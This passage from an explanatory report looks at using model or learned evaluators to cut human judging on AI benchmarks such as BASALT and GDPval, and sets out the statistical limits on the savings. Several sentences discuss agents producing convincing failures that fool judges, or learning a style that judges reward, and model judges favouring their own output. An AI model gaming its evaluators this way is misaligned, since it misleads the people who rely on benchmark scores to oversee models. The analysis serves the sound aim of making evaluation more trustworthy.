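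4. The variance falls by 0.0225 / (105 × 0.25), or about 0.00086, to 0.00164.
5. People would have to judge 0.25 / 0.00164, or about 152, comparisons to reach the same variance without the evaluator.

The evaluator saves 52 human verdicts, which would cost about $250 at BEDD's price. It lowers the standard error of the win rate from 5.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Without tuning, combining the evaluator with the 100 human verdicts would give only the precision of about 118 human verdicts.

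The saving depends heavily on the agreement rate. The next table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Agreement rate | Worth of 100 human verdicts, with 2,000 evaluator verdicts | Worth with unlimited evaluator verdicts | Saving with 2,000 evaluator verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 118 | 119 | $90 |
| 80% | 152 | 156 | $250 |
| 90% | 256 | 278 | $760 |
| 95% | 438 | 526 | $1,640 |

At 80% agreement, any number of evaluator verdicts beyond the first 2,000 would add no more information than four human verdicts.

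These savings would be hard to achieve on BASALT. The benchmark has 11 test worlds per task and recordings of 17 agents, so a new agent has only 187 possible same-world comparisons with them. If people judge 100 of these and the evaluator judges the other 87, the 100 human verdicts are equivalent to about 120 under the formula. That estimate is probably too high, because comparisons that share a video aren't independent. Reaching 2,000 comparisons would require running the old agents in many new worlds.

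The method also assumes that people judge a random sample of the comparisons. BASALT's server chose pairs whose result was hard to predict, so using people's judgments of those pairs would give a misleading correction. A developer also cannot reuse comparisons from the evaluator's training data, because the evaluator probably agrees with people unusually often on those. The method produces a win rate rather than a TrueSkill rating, although a developer could include draws by counting each as half a win.

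### A limit on how many labels an evaluator can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. The proof covers methods that are right on average, use randomly chosen examples and make no assumptions about which examples the judge gets wrong. It also assumes every true label is a yes or a no.

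The condition makes most sense for a test of yes-or-no questions, where the judge's agreement rate is its accuracy on the questions. In a benchmark based on comparisons, an agent's score is its win rate, a different kind of quantity from the judge's accuracy. The worked example doesn't meet the condition, since the evaluator agrees with people 80% of the time and the agent wins only 50%. Another of the paper's theorems does apply there, and under it human verdicts can be worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between human and evaluator verdicts. In the example ρ is 0.6, so the limit is about 1.56.

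High agreement with human judges doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will save them any work. Suppose an agent wins 89% of its comparisons according to the judges, and an evaluator labels a random 89% of them as wins. The evaluator will agree with the judges about 80% of the time and have no overall bias, but the judges will have just as much work to do because its labels contain no information about individual comparisons.

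For BASALT, this means the savings would probably shrink as agents improve. An agent as good as the human players would win most of its comparisons with the 2022 entries. If it won 90%, an evaluator with 90% agreement and equal error rates on wins and losses could make 100 human verdicts as informative as at most 164, compared with 278 when wins and losses are equally common. A developer could restore the balance by comparing the agent with stronger opponents. But closely matched attempts are harder to judge, so the evaluator would probably agree with people less often.

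Savings in experiments have also been modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for several language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. This gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. In earlier work they review, PPI rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, so the 52% in the worked example is about as much as a developer should expect.

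If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit on the gain doubles to a factor of four. Such a judge is plausible for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. Recognising a waterfall is surely easier than building one, but it is less clear whether judging its beauty is also easier for a model.

Assumptions about the judge can also improve an estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of accepting successes and failures into the estimate. Even rough limits on these rates are informative. Suppose a judge accepts between 85% and 95% of successes and between 10% and 20% of failures. If it accepts half of an agent's attempts, the agent's true success rate is between 40% and 53%. But this range is reliable only if the limits hold, and the judge could accept more than 20% of failures from a new agent whose failures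 are more convincing.

### GDPval and its automatic graders

Human judging on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is too expensive for others to repeat. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025, *GDPval*) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and released 220 of them. The tasks require documents, spreadsheets, designs and other professional work, such as a one-page stage plan for a touring band. Experienced professionals needed an average of seven hours per task.

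Experts in the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. They considered style, format and appearance as well as correctness, so the benchmark shares some of BASALT's difficulties. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Each model attempted each of the 220 released tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour, so testing one model required at least roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better.

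OpenAI also offered an experimental automatic grader that used GPT-5 to make the same kind of comparison. To check it, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict from the grader or an expert as 1 for the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the professional's work. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between their scores. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

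The five-point gap is larger than it looks because a tie earns at least half credit against any verdict, so a grader that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%. OpenAI's grader reached about three-quarters of the agreement that experts had with one another, counting only agreement above 50%.

The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own output. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for example because it had no internet access or could run only Python. They recommend grading by expert comparison and do not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

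These agreement rates also suggest that PPI would save little expert time here. If outcomes were balanced and there were no ties, combining 100 expert verdicts with unlimited verdicts from a grader with 65.7% agreement would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 111 expert verdicts alone. Replacing the grader with a second expert would raise this limit only to 121, because experts disagree with each other so much.

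GDPval also used automatic selection followed by human judging. OpenAI prompted a GPT-5 agent to check its work and had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts. Experts' preference for the agent's work rose by five percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to the prompt, so it isn't clear how much the judge contributed, but the expert comparisons confirmed that the work had improved.

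### A leaderboard judged by models

The release of the 220 tasks let others run the benchmark without OpenAI's experts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, used the tasks to build a leaderboard, whose current version is *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. AI judges compare two models' attempts at a time, and the results are converted into Elo ratings.

The first version of the leaderboard used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business*. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes an upgrade on 15 June 2026 that replaced this judge with a rotating panel of three models and set the work of human experts at about 1000 on the scale. LabIndex, a website about AI benchmarks, reports that the new version has a weight of 20% in Artificial Analysis' overall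 Intelligence Index, more than any other test.

Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, criticised the upgrade the next day for relying on AI judges and found the human rating unclear. The second point matters because a rating of 1000 for human work doesn't mean that people judged the comparison. If the AI judges prefer the way models write, all models will score better against professionals than they would if an expert judged.

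By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* listed version 2.1 of the leaderboard among its additional tests, which no longer count towards the Intelligence Index. A panel of models still judges this version.

| Version | Judges | Reference point | Role in the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GDPval | Experts in the occupation | A professional's work on the same task | None |
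| First GDPval-AA | Gemini 3 Pro | Other models | Included in version 4.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Rotating panel of three models | Human experts' work at about 1000 | 20% of version 4.1 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Panel of models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | Outside version 5.0.1 |

In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating had a margin of about 26 points either way. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51.4% of comparisons. If the judges favoured one of these models even slightly, they could change which came first.

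OpenAI's own results remain separate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its GDPval scores from OpenAI's public leaderboard and describes the scoring as blind comparison by experts. The same tasks are therefore used both for an expert assessment of whether models match professionals and for a cheaper ranking of models based on grading by other models. A reader who sees only the name "GDPval" could confuse the two.

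### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another way to save human effort is to have the evaluator score clear cases and send doubtful ones to people. This works only if the evaluator's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues point out that this approach can introduce a new bias if the evaluated model's performance affects which cases the evaluator sends to people.

In the earlier example, agent A succeeds in 50% of its attempts and agent B in 40%, but the evaluator ranks B first because B's failures are more convincing. Suppose the evaluator assigns low confidence to every success it wrongly rejects and high confidence to every failure it wrongly accepts. If people review only the low-confidence verdicts, they correct all 18 mistaken rejections but none of the mistaken acceptances. Agreement over the 400 attempts rises from 85% to 90%, but B still leads by 58% to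 52.5%.

To catch confident mistakes, people also need to judge a random sample of the cases that the evaluator scores with high confidence. A developer can use stratified PPI, which means grouping the cases by confidence, having people judge more of the uncertain ones, and applying PPI within each group. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with leading models, this rarely improved by more than a factor of two on ordinary stratified sampling, which uses the same groups but only human judgments.

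A developer could also have the model judge some questions and people judge the others. When Zhou and colleagues compared a model judge with experts, the two agreed in 97.5% of cases on which program used more relevant measures, 60% on how closely the code followed the plan, and 50% on which program had the better plan. If people had handled those last two questions, the model's agreement with the experts would have averaged 88% on the other three, compared with 75% on all five. These figures come from only 40 cases and may not hold elsewhere.

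BASALT's forms already separate questions in a similar way. A learned evaluator might reliably answer whether a waterfall exists, leaving people to judge the location and the picture. Those qualities made human judges necessary, but a judge might need less time for each comparison.

### Fresh judgements for each generation

Every new generation of agents needs some new human verdicts, even if the evaluator has been accurate before. Dorner and colleagues show why with a judge that answers yes-or-no questions. Suppose it gets 80 out of 100 right. One new model answers those 80 correctly plus five more, for a true score of 85%, and another answers them correctly plus 15 more, for a true score of 95%. If the judge's answers serve as the key, the first model scores 95% and the second 85%, because the first shares 15 of the judge's mistakes and the second only five.

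The ranking reverses because the judge counts each improvement as an error. In a more realistic test, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU strongly disturbed the ranking but didn't fully reverse it. A video evaluator may avoid the problem because it doesn't have to do the task itself. But one trained on the 2022 BASALT verdicts could similarly mark down good techniques that no agent had used at the time.

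New verdicts can be hard to get when the original judges were specialists. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on decisions that European executives face, found human evaluation the best way to assess such open-ended tasks. It also warns that adding newer models becomes less feasible over time, because the organisers lose access to the experts who judged the first ones. Different judges would produce different results, which the organisers would have to check against the old ones.

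BASALT has an advantage here because Minecraft players are much easier to find than executives. New judges could also use the published videos to repeat some of the old comparisons. Repeating 50 would cost about $240 and could show whether their standards differed noticeably from those of the 2022 judges.

### Hidden and changing evaluators

The case for hiding an evaluator rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and current benchmarks are often open about theirs. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its tasks private but publishes its grading instructions and names many of its judges. This lets others examine the method but makes the evaluator easy to copy. Private tasks make it harder to prepare for particular questions, but they don't stop an agent from learning a style that the judges score highly.

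Changing the evaluator makes it hard to compare scores over time, as the GDPval-AA ratings show. GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1428, and Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.1 with 1866. The difference doesn't measure progress, because both the judges and the scale had changed. These changes also don't show whether replacing a judge stops agents from exploiting its weaknesses. To find out, the company would have to run both judges on the same attempts and compare their verdicts with people's.

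### Panels of judges

Using several models as judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of three judges accepts 15% of an agent's failures and their errors are independent, a majority will accept only about 6%. If the same failures fool all three, the majority will still accept 15%.

Some panels assign each comparison to a single judge instead of taking a vote. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, chooses each judge from a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one family of models. If each judge favoured its own family by nine percentage points, choosing judges evenly would reduce each of those families' average advantage to three points, but a model from a company with no judge on the panel would still get no advantage. Each verdict is also no more reliable than the judge that made it.

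There is some evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that earlier studies found errors in the same direction across model families. It calls this suggestive because all of its own agents and judges came from one family.

A panel therefore needs to be checked against human verdicts, and there can be fewer of these than it seems. In the same paper's test of code quality, experts had scored only 15 of the 54 examples, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement was therefore between models.
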